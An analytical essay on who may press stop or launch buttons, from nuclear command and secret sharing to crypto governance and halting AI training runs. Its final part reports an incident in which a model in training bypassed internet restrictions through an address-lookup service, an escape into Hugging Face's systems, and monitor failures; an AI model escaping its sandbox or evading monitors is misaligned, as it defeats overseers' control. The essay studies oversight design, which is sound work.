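The owner of a nuclear weapon wants it to work every time the right person orders it and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. If an enemy believes a surprise attack would leave the United States unable to respond, it has a reason to attack early in a crisis. But a single unintended explosion could start a war.

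Steps that help meet one demand often make it harder to meet the other. A president who lets field commanders fire on their own judgement makes retaliation more certain, because an enemy can't prevent it by destroying Washington. But this also means that many more people might fire in confusion.

Some safeguards mostly avoid this trade-off. American warheads contain sensors that block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin and altitude changes of a real flight, so nobody can set one off by dropping it. Coded locks, which the US military calls permissive action links, are more of a compromise because they keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, whether that person is a thief or part of a legitimate crew. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, after members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very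 little to stop an ally from taking off with them. The US Navy did not put such locks on its missile submarines until the 1990s, because a submarine in wartime might never receive the code.

Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer himself, said that the Air Force set the unlock code for those missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow down a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used that code. (Whoever tried eight zeros on the LessWrong button in 2019 had presumably heard Blair's version.)

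If Blair was right, the zeros were an example of what Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly senior commanders restrict the people below them, the more reason those people have to get around the restrictions, and the commanders may never find out. Feaver therefore thinks the rules about who holds the codes matter more than the locks, and the people who follow the rules matter most.

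### Two officers and five crews

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with an American nuclear weapon. The second person must know the job well enough to notice when the first does something wrong.

Launching a Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, takes the rule further. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that five underground crews, each with two officers, together control a squadron of 50 missiles. When an order arrives, a crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the order. The officers enter the number of the war plan and unlock the missiles with further codes from the order. At the set time they turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

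Each crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. Even if the other three crews refused, the missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order.

Two of five is a low threshold for such a destructive act, but it makes sense because the crews can't unlock the missiles without the codes in the order. The voting rule can therefore be designed to prevent missed presses. An attack might destroy some crews, and others might refuse. If each crew had only a 50% chance of surviving and obeying, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time under the two-of-five rule, compared with 3% if all five crews were required.

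Published descriptions of the Minuteman system also include a delay. One crew's vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another crew cancels. A second vote launches them without the wait. A single surviving crew can therefore retaliate, but if one crew goes rogue with stolen codes, the other four have time to stop it.

| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | The president |
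| Turning the keys in a Minuteman control centre | Both officers |
| Launching a Minuteman squadron | Two of five crews |
| Launching from a submarine | Reportedly four people, including the captain |

### Why one person gives the order

The first row is the exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, the president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He proves his identity with a code from a card nicknamed the biscuit. The code doesn't unlock any weapons, though many people think it does. The Pentagon's command centre can then send the order to the crews in about a minute.

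This arrangement began as a restraint on the military. Harry Truman took control of the atomic bomb in August 1945, after generals and officials had done most of the planning for its use on Japan, and a 1948 policy paper formalized the president's authority. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair credits the system with taking the decision out of the military's hands.

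The other main argument is speed. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Warning centres need part of that time to assess the attack, and sending an order takes more, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If he needed a second official's approval, that official might be dead, out of reach or unable to decide. Knight-Boyle also objects on constitutional grounds that an unelected official would have a veto over the elected commander-in-chief.

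The problem of an official who can't be reached is fairly easy to solve, because the law could name several substitutes, just as a group can appoint spare holders. Finding an official who would provide an independent check is harder. The president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss him, so a president who wanted a compliant secretary could probably find one.

Speed matters much less if the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because no missiles are on their way and an hour of argument does little harm. The case for sole authority is mostly about retaliation, although most of the fear about it concerns a first strike.

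### Could the military refuse?

Officers must disobey an unlawful order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, he would ask why they were having the conversation and bring in other senior officials. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, was more worried about a president who became erratic during a war, when a strike is easier to justify and officers have fewer grounds to object.

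Only commanders at the top of the military could refuse in this way, because a launch crew in a bunker knows that the order is genuine but not why the president gave it. The crew has to assume that someone above them has checked.

Officials have sometimes tried to add a check informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, made a similar request near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to enforce this, and an enemy who heard of either arrangement might have wondered whether the president was still in control.

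### Proposals to add more people

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose requiring two certifications before a nuclear first strike. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a deputy. The rule wouldn't apply during an enemy attack, which answers the objection that certification would slow the response.

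They intend their proposal partly to ensure that proper orders are carried out. Today, an officer who doubts an order must either obey it or rely on his own reading of the law. With the certificates, he could obey an order that had them and refuse one that didn't. The extra officials might also catch a hacker's forged order if they contacted the president through a separate channel.

Critics ask who would decide whether an enemy attack was under way, a question that could cause confusion when there was least time to settle it. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to the proposal, points out that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the system would work under a president unlike the earlier ones, because it has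 never had to stop a president who was determined to launch.

Other proposals would involve Congress. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate with six colleagues, would deny money for a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A companion bill is before the House. Another House bill, from Scott Peters, would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

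The issue became more urgent for many people on 7 April 2026, when Trump wrote during the conflict with Iran that "a whole civilization will die tonight". *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article from that June, called for a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before a first use, except in a declared war or an imminent nuclear attack. Consultation is a weaker check than consent, since the president could listen and go ahead anyway, but it would force a delay and involve other people in the discussion.

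None of these proposals has become law. Markey's bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Defense Daily's *House Heads For Recess Without Moving On NDAA After Procedural Vote Fails* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. All of Markey's co-sponsors vote with the Democrats, so his bill now has better prospects. But it will expire when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce it, and they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A president could also limit his own authority by executive order, but the next president could revoke the order.

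### Three officers in a submarine

People who want more officers to have a say often cite Vasili Arkhipov. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the crew had lost contact with Moscow and didn't know. The air was foul, and parts of the boat were hotter than 45°C. The Americans didn't realise that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

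In the popular version, the captain and the political officer voted to fire the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov, who also had to agree, refused. He was aboard because he was chief of staff of the submarine brigade. On the other boats, the agreement of two officers would have been enough.

The story depends heavily on the account of Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on the submarine. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that the crew would sink the Americans even if it killed them, and ordered the torpedo made ready. After talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote. Another captain from the same mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order.

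In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, when B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine, fired their guns nearby and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and started a war. He doesn't mention a vote either.

It is therefore hard to say that a three-person rule prevented a nuclear war. The more modest version of the story still supports having other people in the room, since an exhausted captain apparently reconsidered after talking to two colleagues. But all three had heard the same explosions and breathed the same air, and a group under shared conditions like these is less reliable than three officers who form their opinions separately.

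The submarine's crew could also have fired the torpedo without a code from Moscow, whatever their orders said. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. B-59 shows why, because the government had given the crew a nuclear weapon and then lost the means to tell them what was going on.

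### Perimeter

By the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared the opposite error, that an American strike might kill everyone able to order retaliation before they had decided whether to do so. In response, they built Perimeter, a system that went on duty in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, later described how it operated.

Leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shaking, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked for contact with the General Staff. If there had been explosions and contact had been lost, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to any surviving missiles.

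Western writers often call the system Dead Hand and treat it as a real version of Kahn's doomsday machine. By Yarynich's account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system and rejected it, so people still had to take the final step. Feaver says American leaders have also always thought it foolhardy to remove people from the launch sequence, although the technology to do so has existed for decades.

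Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer because a leader who is confident that someone will retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The argument is sound within limits, and it resembles the case for missile submarines. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so, like the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

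The three conditions are also less independent than they look. Leaders are most likely to switch the system on in a crisis, and one nuclear explosion in Moscow, even from an accident or a terrorist attack, could both set off the sensors and cut the links. The officers in the bunker would then have to decide, without being able to consult anyone, whether a war had begun.

Russian officials have said that Perimeter still exists, but it is unclear whether it is on duty now. IBTimes UK's *Russia's Facility 1335 Nuclear Bunker in Urals Linked to Cold War* (2026) reports that an investigation linked extensive building work at a command bunker to the system, but experts disagree over whether Russia has reactivated it.

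### Splitting a secret

The controls described so far depend on locks, procedures and people who follow them. Cryptography can enforce a threshold more directly, by making it mathematically necessary to have the required number of approvals. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the code for a button is 7, and a group wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. A trusted person, called the dealer, picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line

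*f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11.*

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At *x* = 1 the line gives 10. At *x* = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at *x* = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The three holders receive the points (1,10), (2,2) and (3,5), and the dealer destroys the record of the line.

Two points determine a line. If the first two holders meet, they find the slope by subtracting 10 from 2, which gives −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from the first point by subtracting 3 from 10, which gives the secret, 7. The second and third holders find the same slope, since 5 − 2 is 3. They go back two steps from the second point and get 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders can also recover the secret.

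A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add to 10, modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities, each equally likely. This requires the dealer to choose the slope at random from 0 to 10. If the dealer ruled out a slope of 0, the first holder could rule out 10 as the secret.

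A real secret needs a number far larger than 11, because a thief could guess the secret in this example in at most eleven tries. To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of *k* needs a curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1, and the dealer can give out as many points as there are holders.

The dealer can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. If the president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, the president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and it takes three executives to sign without anyone more senior.

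If two of the three holders lose their shares, nobody can ever recover the secret, so a threshold can cause a permanent missed press. A dishonest holder can also spoil the result. If the second holder claims her share is 3 instead of 2, she and the first holder will calculate a secret of 6 with no sign of an error. The third holder's share would expose the error, because it doesn't lie on the line through the other two.

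The secret also stops being divided once the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the computer that combines them can copy the secret and act alone next time. Newer methods let holders jointly approve an action without assembling the secret in one place, but the holders can still approve the wrong action, as Bybit's signers did.

### The internet's key ceremonies

The system that protects the internet's root zone is a working example. The root zone is the top level of the directory that computers use to find addresses, and it lists, for instance, who runs .com. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the entries. The signing key has an always/never problem too, because a thief who stole it could sign false entries, but if its owners lost it, the signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would reject genuine entries.

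ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps copies of the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from outside the organisation, who hold the keys to boxes of smartcards. At least three of the seven must attend to switch on a device. A separate group of seven holds shares that would help restore a backup if both sites failed, and any five shares would be enough.

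About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet for a ceremony lasting several hours. They follow a script, record the serial numbers on sealed bags, and stream the event online. They mainly sign the working keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, will use over the next three months. Before anyone signs, a Verisign representative confirms a short fingerprint of the request, and those present compare it with the one on their own screen, a check that Bybit's signers didn't have. The volunteers can't turn off the internet, despite what many newspaper articles have suggested.

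Spare volunteers protect against illness and missed flights, but they couldn't help in February 2020, when the lock on one of the safes failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic stopped most volunteers from travelling, so some mailed their keys to ICANN. The staff then signed nine months' worth of working keys at once instead of three.

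The postponement did no harm because ICANN holds each ceremony well before the old signatures expire. A group that leaves time for a second attempt can use a much stricter threshold than a president who has ten minutes to decide.

### Waiting before a press takes effect

A delay can also give people time to notice a false press. The press starts a clock, and certain people can cancel it before time runs out. Banks fit some safes with time locks, so that even a robber with the combination has to wait, which gives the police time to arrive. Many projects on blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, delay approved changes to their programs by a day or more.

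Delay helps even when nobody else is watching, because some presses are impulsive. In a 2017 study of American gun laws, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that making buyers wait a few days for a gun reduced gun killings by about 17%. A delay would probably also stop some people who would press a destruction button in a rage.

Cancelling a press has its own threshold, which is the number of people who must object. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people watch for false presses during a 24-hour wait. Each has a 60% chance of recognising a false press and a 2% chance of objecting to a proper one, and they judge independently.

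| Objections needed to cancel | False presses that get through | Proper presses wrongly cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |

For a destruction option, one objection should usually be enough to cancel a press, at least if the holders can press again after discussing it. Requiring two may be better if a proper press is urgent and the group could not easily repeat it. The watchers must learn about the press as soon as it happens, because a wait that starts on a Friday night, while everyone is asleep or away, protects much less than its length suggests.

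The delay after a press should be extended only until another hour would do more harm in real emergencies than it would prevent by catching false presses. This means no delay for a factory's emergency stop, but it might mean a month for a power to delete an archive.

Delay is hardest to apply to nuclear retaliation, because an incoming strike may destroy the ability to retaliate during the wait. Winnefeld (2019) argues in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that a delayed response option would make everyone safer. Dumbacher describes a similar idea, called "decide under attack", in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* The president would decide to retaliate while missiles were in the air but tell the military to wait until a set hour. If no explosions followed, the president could presumably cancel the order, which is impossible once the missiles have launched. Dumbacher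 doubts that the military will adopt the idea, since allies and enemies might have less faith in the American response.

Some former officials would build the delay into the weapons by taking land-based missiles off alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to stay on and often fail to restart. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles ready, and that whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike. Traders rush in a similar way before a trading halt. Delay is safer for missiles in submarines.

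### A code next to the heart

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation expert, suggested a different obstacle in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. He proposed putting the launch code in a capsule and implanting it beside a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would follow the president, carrying a heavy butcher's knife. To launch nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with the knife.

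Fisher wanted the president to picture the deaths he would be ordering. An official can choose a numbered war plan without thinking about anyone dying, but having to stab a young man on the White House carpet would make that impossible. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified by the idea. One said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "he might never push the button."

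The friend had a point, though people usually tell this story as a joke at the Pentagon's expense. If nuclear deterrence works, that is partly because enemies expect the president to retaliate, and Fisher's obstacle would be just as hard to overcome when the attack is real.

A simple calculation shows what is odd about the proposal. Using the earlier symbols, with *F* and *M* for the harm of a false and a missed press, suppose that pressing also costs an amount *c*, and that the presser cares about all of these harms equally. Pressing is then worthwhile only when the chance *p* of a real need satisfies

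*p > (F + c) / (F + M).*

If *F* and *M* are both 100 million deaths, adding the volunteer's death raises the threshold from 50% to 50.0000005%, which would hardly affect a president who coldly compared death tolls. The proposal works only on a president who finds it harder to accept one death in front of him than millions far away. Fisher was betting that most presidents are like that, which seems right, but the most ruthless ones are the least likely to be.

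It may also be wrong to let anyone volunteer for this. A less gruesome version could require the president to speak to someone from the target city or read out the expected number of deaths. Nobody knows how much effect that would have.

### MakerDAO's expensive stop button

MakerDAO charged money for a press. It ran Dai, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Borrowers created Dai by locking up other cryptocurrencies as security, and holders of a second token, MKR, voted on the rules. An emergency shutdown would freeze the system and let people exchange their Dai for a share of the locked-up cryptocurrencies.

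To trigger a shutdown without a vote, MKR holders had to pay tokens into a program that would never return them. When the system launched in November 2019, the threshold was 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply. At roughly $500 a token, a press cost about $25 million.

This price kept out pranksters, and any number of holders could share it. But those who paid would lose their tokens while everyone who used Dai would benefit, so each holder had a reason to wait for others to pay. Fisher's proposal doesn't have this problem. MakerDAO's designers suggested that a relaunched system could repay those who had acted for good reason. The price would then be more like a deposit, which people lose only if others judge the press to be wrong.

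The dollar cost of pressing the button also moved with the price of MKR. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in March 2020, MKR lost around half its value, so the button became cheaper to press just as people had more reason to panic and more reason to need it. As the system grew, voters raised the threshold in steps, to at least 150,000 MKR. This made a malicious shutdown more expensive but required more people to sacrifice their tokens in a real emergency.

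The button was partly meant to stop a hostile takeover of the votes. In December 2019 the programmer Micah Zoltu pointed out that it wouldn't have worked, because approved changes could take effect at once. Someone with about $20 million of MKR might outvote everybody else and take about $340 million of collateral before anyone could destroy the tokens needed to press the button. MakerDAO responded by making changes wait 24 hours, which gave honest holders time to press it.

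MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in 2024 and moved its voting to a new token the following year. A trigger that counts destroyed MKR, the old token, no longer represents its voters, so the original design is now mainly of historical interest.

### How an outsider bypassed every signature

A threshold protects a button only if there is no other way to press it. In 2017 many companies kept their money in wallets from Parity, a software firm. These wallets ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, and an owner could require, say, two of three people to approve each payment. To save space, hundreds of wallets relied on one shared program for most of their functions, including checking signatures.

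That program was also built as a wallet, but nobody had ever set it up, so it had no owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the setup function and became its owner. He then called another function that made the program destroy itself. "I accidentally killed it," he wrote on Parity's public page for reporting faults.

He neither had nor needed approval from the people whose wallets depended on the shared program. Once it was gone, 587 wallets could no longer send money, however many of their owners agreed. They held about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The approval thresholds had protected each wallet from its own signers and from thieves, but they didn't apply to the self-destruct function.

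A blank entry for the owner let a stranger become an owner, much as a blank karma record let newcomers past the access rule in the 2022 forum exercise. Someone had suggested that August that Parity set up the shared program, but the company saw this as a convenience and planned to deal with it later.

The shared program behind Parity's wallets had no obvious need for a self-destruct function, and removing the function would have been safer than guarding it. Parity later asked the Ethereum community to restore the program. This would have rescued the money but set a precedent for rewriting the system's history after an accident. In 2018 a majority opposed the change in a vote weighted by holdings, and the money remained inaccessible.

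## Who can order an AI system to halt

AI companies have begun to build stop controls for their own models and used them several times in 2026. Whether an AI system would comply with a halt is a technical question, separate from who may order one, on what evidence, and who may end it.

### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a model on a search task about the writer of a blog post. The model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how the model found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After receiving a reply that named the capital of France, the model sent 18 more questions.

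According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's actions, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were then unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

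OpenAI already had a rule that seems to cover this. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is sensible for a stop option. If the rule applied in September, the staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours. The failure of the automatic stop may have misled them, since a run that is still going can look like one somebody decided to leave alone.

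Even a 30-minute check before stopping a run may take too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that idle computers cost $100,000 an hour and one alert in 50 is real. Stopping every run immediately and then checking for half an hour wastes up to $50,000 on each of the 49 false alerts, or up to $2.45 million for each real one. If an escaped model could do more damage than that in half an hour, the monitor should stop the run before people investigate.

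In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt research jobs. Every job gets an identification number, which it must include in each request for model output. The software running the model checks the number with Control Room and rejects the request if somebody has stopped the job. The block takes effect within 35 seconds of the stop order arriving, and it works even if the researcher's own code is broken. If Control Room itself fails, no research job can use the frontier models until it recovers. That design would be dangerous for a model that a hospital relies on, but a research laboratory can tolerate losing a few hours of work.

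A researcher or a monitoring system can order a halt with OpenAI's kill switch, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It is less clear whether any researcher can stop a colleague's job. OpenAI has not published how often the kill switch has been used or how many of the stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the monitors stop too many jobs or too few.

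The 35 seconds matter less than they seem to, because nearly all the delay in September came before anybody gave the halt order. A faster switch would not have shortened that delay. The more useful change is that a monitor can now send the order itself if it rates the problem as serious enough.

### Who lets it start again

In guidelines that OpenAI published in late September, several senior managers review a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough, and each of them can veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. One person can stop a run, but three have to agree before it starts. Starting a run should take more approvals than stopping one, just as restarting a leaky pipeline should take more approvals than shutting it down.

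The three vetoes are less independent than they look, though, because the reviewers work for the same company, feel the same pressure from competitors and read the same document. The safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. All three reviewers could have accepted the first assumption, so someone who tested it by attacking the training environment would have been more useful.

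The guidelines also recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would help if an engineer were asleep, but it would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged that alert within minutes.

After the incident, OpenAI halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. By its own account, the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It would restart only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access. OpenAI decided never to resume the run that had caused the incident. After an earlier incident in July, it had restarted its research jobs one at a time, which is slower than lifting a general halt but limits a mistaken approval to one job.

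It is less clear who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deploying models, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, but says only that the advisory group "may" review the decision. The final decision therefore appears to rest with executives who are also accountable for the cost of a continued halt. The September guidelines are meant to correct these incentives by counting safety cases and incident response in the performance reviews of the managers who run the training. How well this works will depend on what else the reviews reward.

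### Promising to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, once had a stricter policy on paper, which committed it to pause training if a model's dangers outgrew the company's safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

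Critics reply that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, because that is when a company without one is most likely to find a reason to continue. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which more than 1,000 people signed. The organisers cited the February decision. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing at the front makes its rivals go faster, though perhaps also more safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but thinks that a leader can pull the others towards better practices.

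When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Then on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No promise required the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

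TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened, since nobody outside saw the original start date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post concedes that the company probably did postpone something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay looks real, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own work, and Anthropic could end it at any time.

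A promise to stop if everyone else does isn't much better, because it gives each company a veto over stopping. If five companies judged independently and each had an 80% chance of recognising a real danger, all five would stop only about 33% of the time.

Companies could agree in advance on what would trigger a halt. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable models may become before developers can show that they can monitor them reliably. One reason it gave was that its own pause in September had set it back against competitors, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A shared test would leave less room for argument, but if it missed a danger, every company would be misled at once. Huijts also warns in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that an agreement to slow down could break EU competition law if it restricted innovation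 or kept newcomers out, though he thinks companies may be able to discuss safety standards if they are careful.

### What governments can order

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to let the person overseeing the system halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The company using the system appoints that person, who must have the training and authority for the job. Article 14 also has a form of two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their face. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

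Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Even without the delay, they would not have helped with the September incident. Huijts points out that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release.

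In the United States, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require large developers to keep the means to restrict or shut down their own systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

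The secretary would first have to find that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents would include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order or hiding its actions from monitors, as well as unintended behaviour that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might begin by telling the company to disable one capability. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

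One official would hold the power, and two others would only advise. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says the government is "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. There is no record from which to estimate the chance of misuse, but the bill would limit the harm of a mistaken order. A company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run), so it could switch the model back on.

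The bill's scope may be a bigger weakness. It covers systems that outsiders can use and that earn their developer at least $500 million a year, so it might not cover an unreleased research model. Experimental models caused both the Hugging Face break-in and the September incident.

Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December, and none was law. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the release would have to wait until the regulator decided. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards,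 and its regulator would probably have to make a case against each model it wanted to block.

The SAFE AI draft would give officials better evidence, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Without them, an official deciding whether to halt a training run would depend largely on what the company chose to report. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

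President Trump is the main obstacle to all of these bills. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*). The new Congress will have at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat, supporters would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours sees some signs that kill switches could win that many votes, but it doubts that strong limits on AI development could.

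### Agreeing to stop together

An American halt would not stop a Chinese company, and each government can use the other as a reason to continue. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that states build an "off switch", a shared ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would locate specialised chips, put large groups of them under inspection and agree on prohibited uses. A draft treaty from the institute that November goes further and would impose the halt from the start. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas a large data centre has tens of thousands.

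The best argument for the off switch is that states can build it before they agree on whether to use it. It would take years to track the chips and train inspectors, so this is one of the few buttons a group has to start building before it knows of any need. It is also an option to stop rather than destroy, since the chips would remain after the halt. If every state could see that the others had stopped, none would have to fear falling behind.

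The main objection is that a state could cheat. As researchers find ways to train models with less computing power, the limits have to come down, and inspectors have to watch smaller clusters that are easier to hide. A state that cheated successfully might end up with the only advanced AI. Amodei has this risk in mind when he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

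Choosing a voting rule would also be difficult. If any one state could order a halt, a country that was behind could call one just to catch up. If every state had to agree, the country in the lead could refuse. A country that was behind would also have little reason to vote to restart. Using an agreed measurement as the trigger would help, but only if the states trusted whoever took it.

Governments are still far from this. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline would let one side explain an accident to the other, but wouldn't let either check that the other had stopped.

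### Threatening to sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain their rivals without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying.

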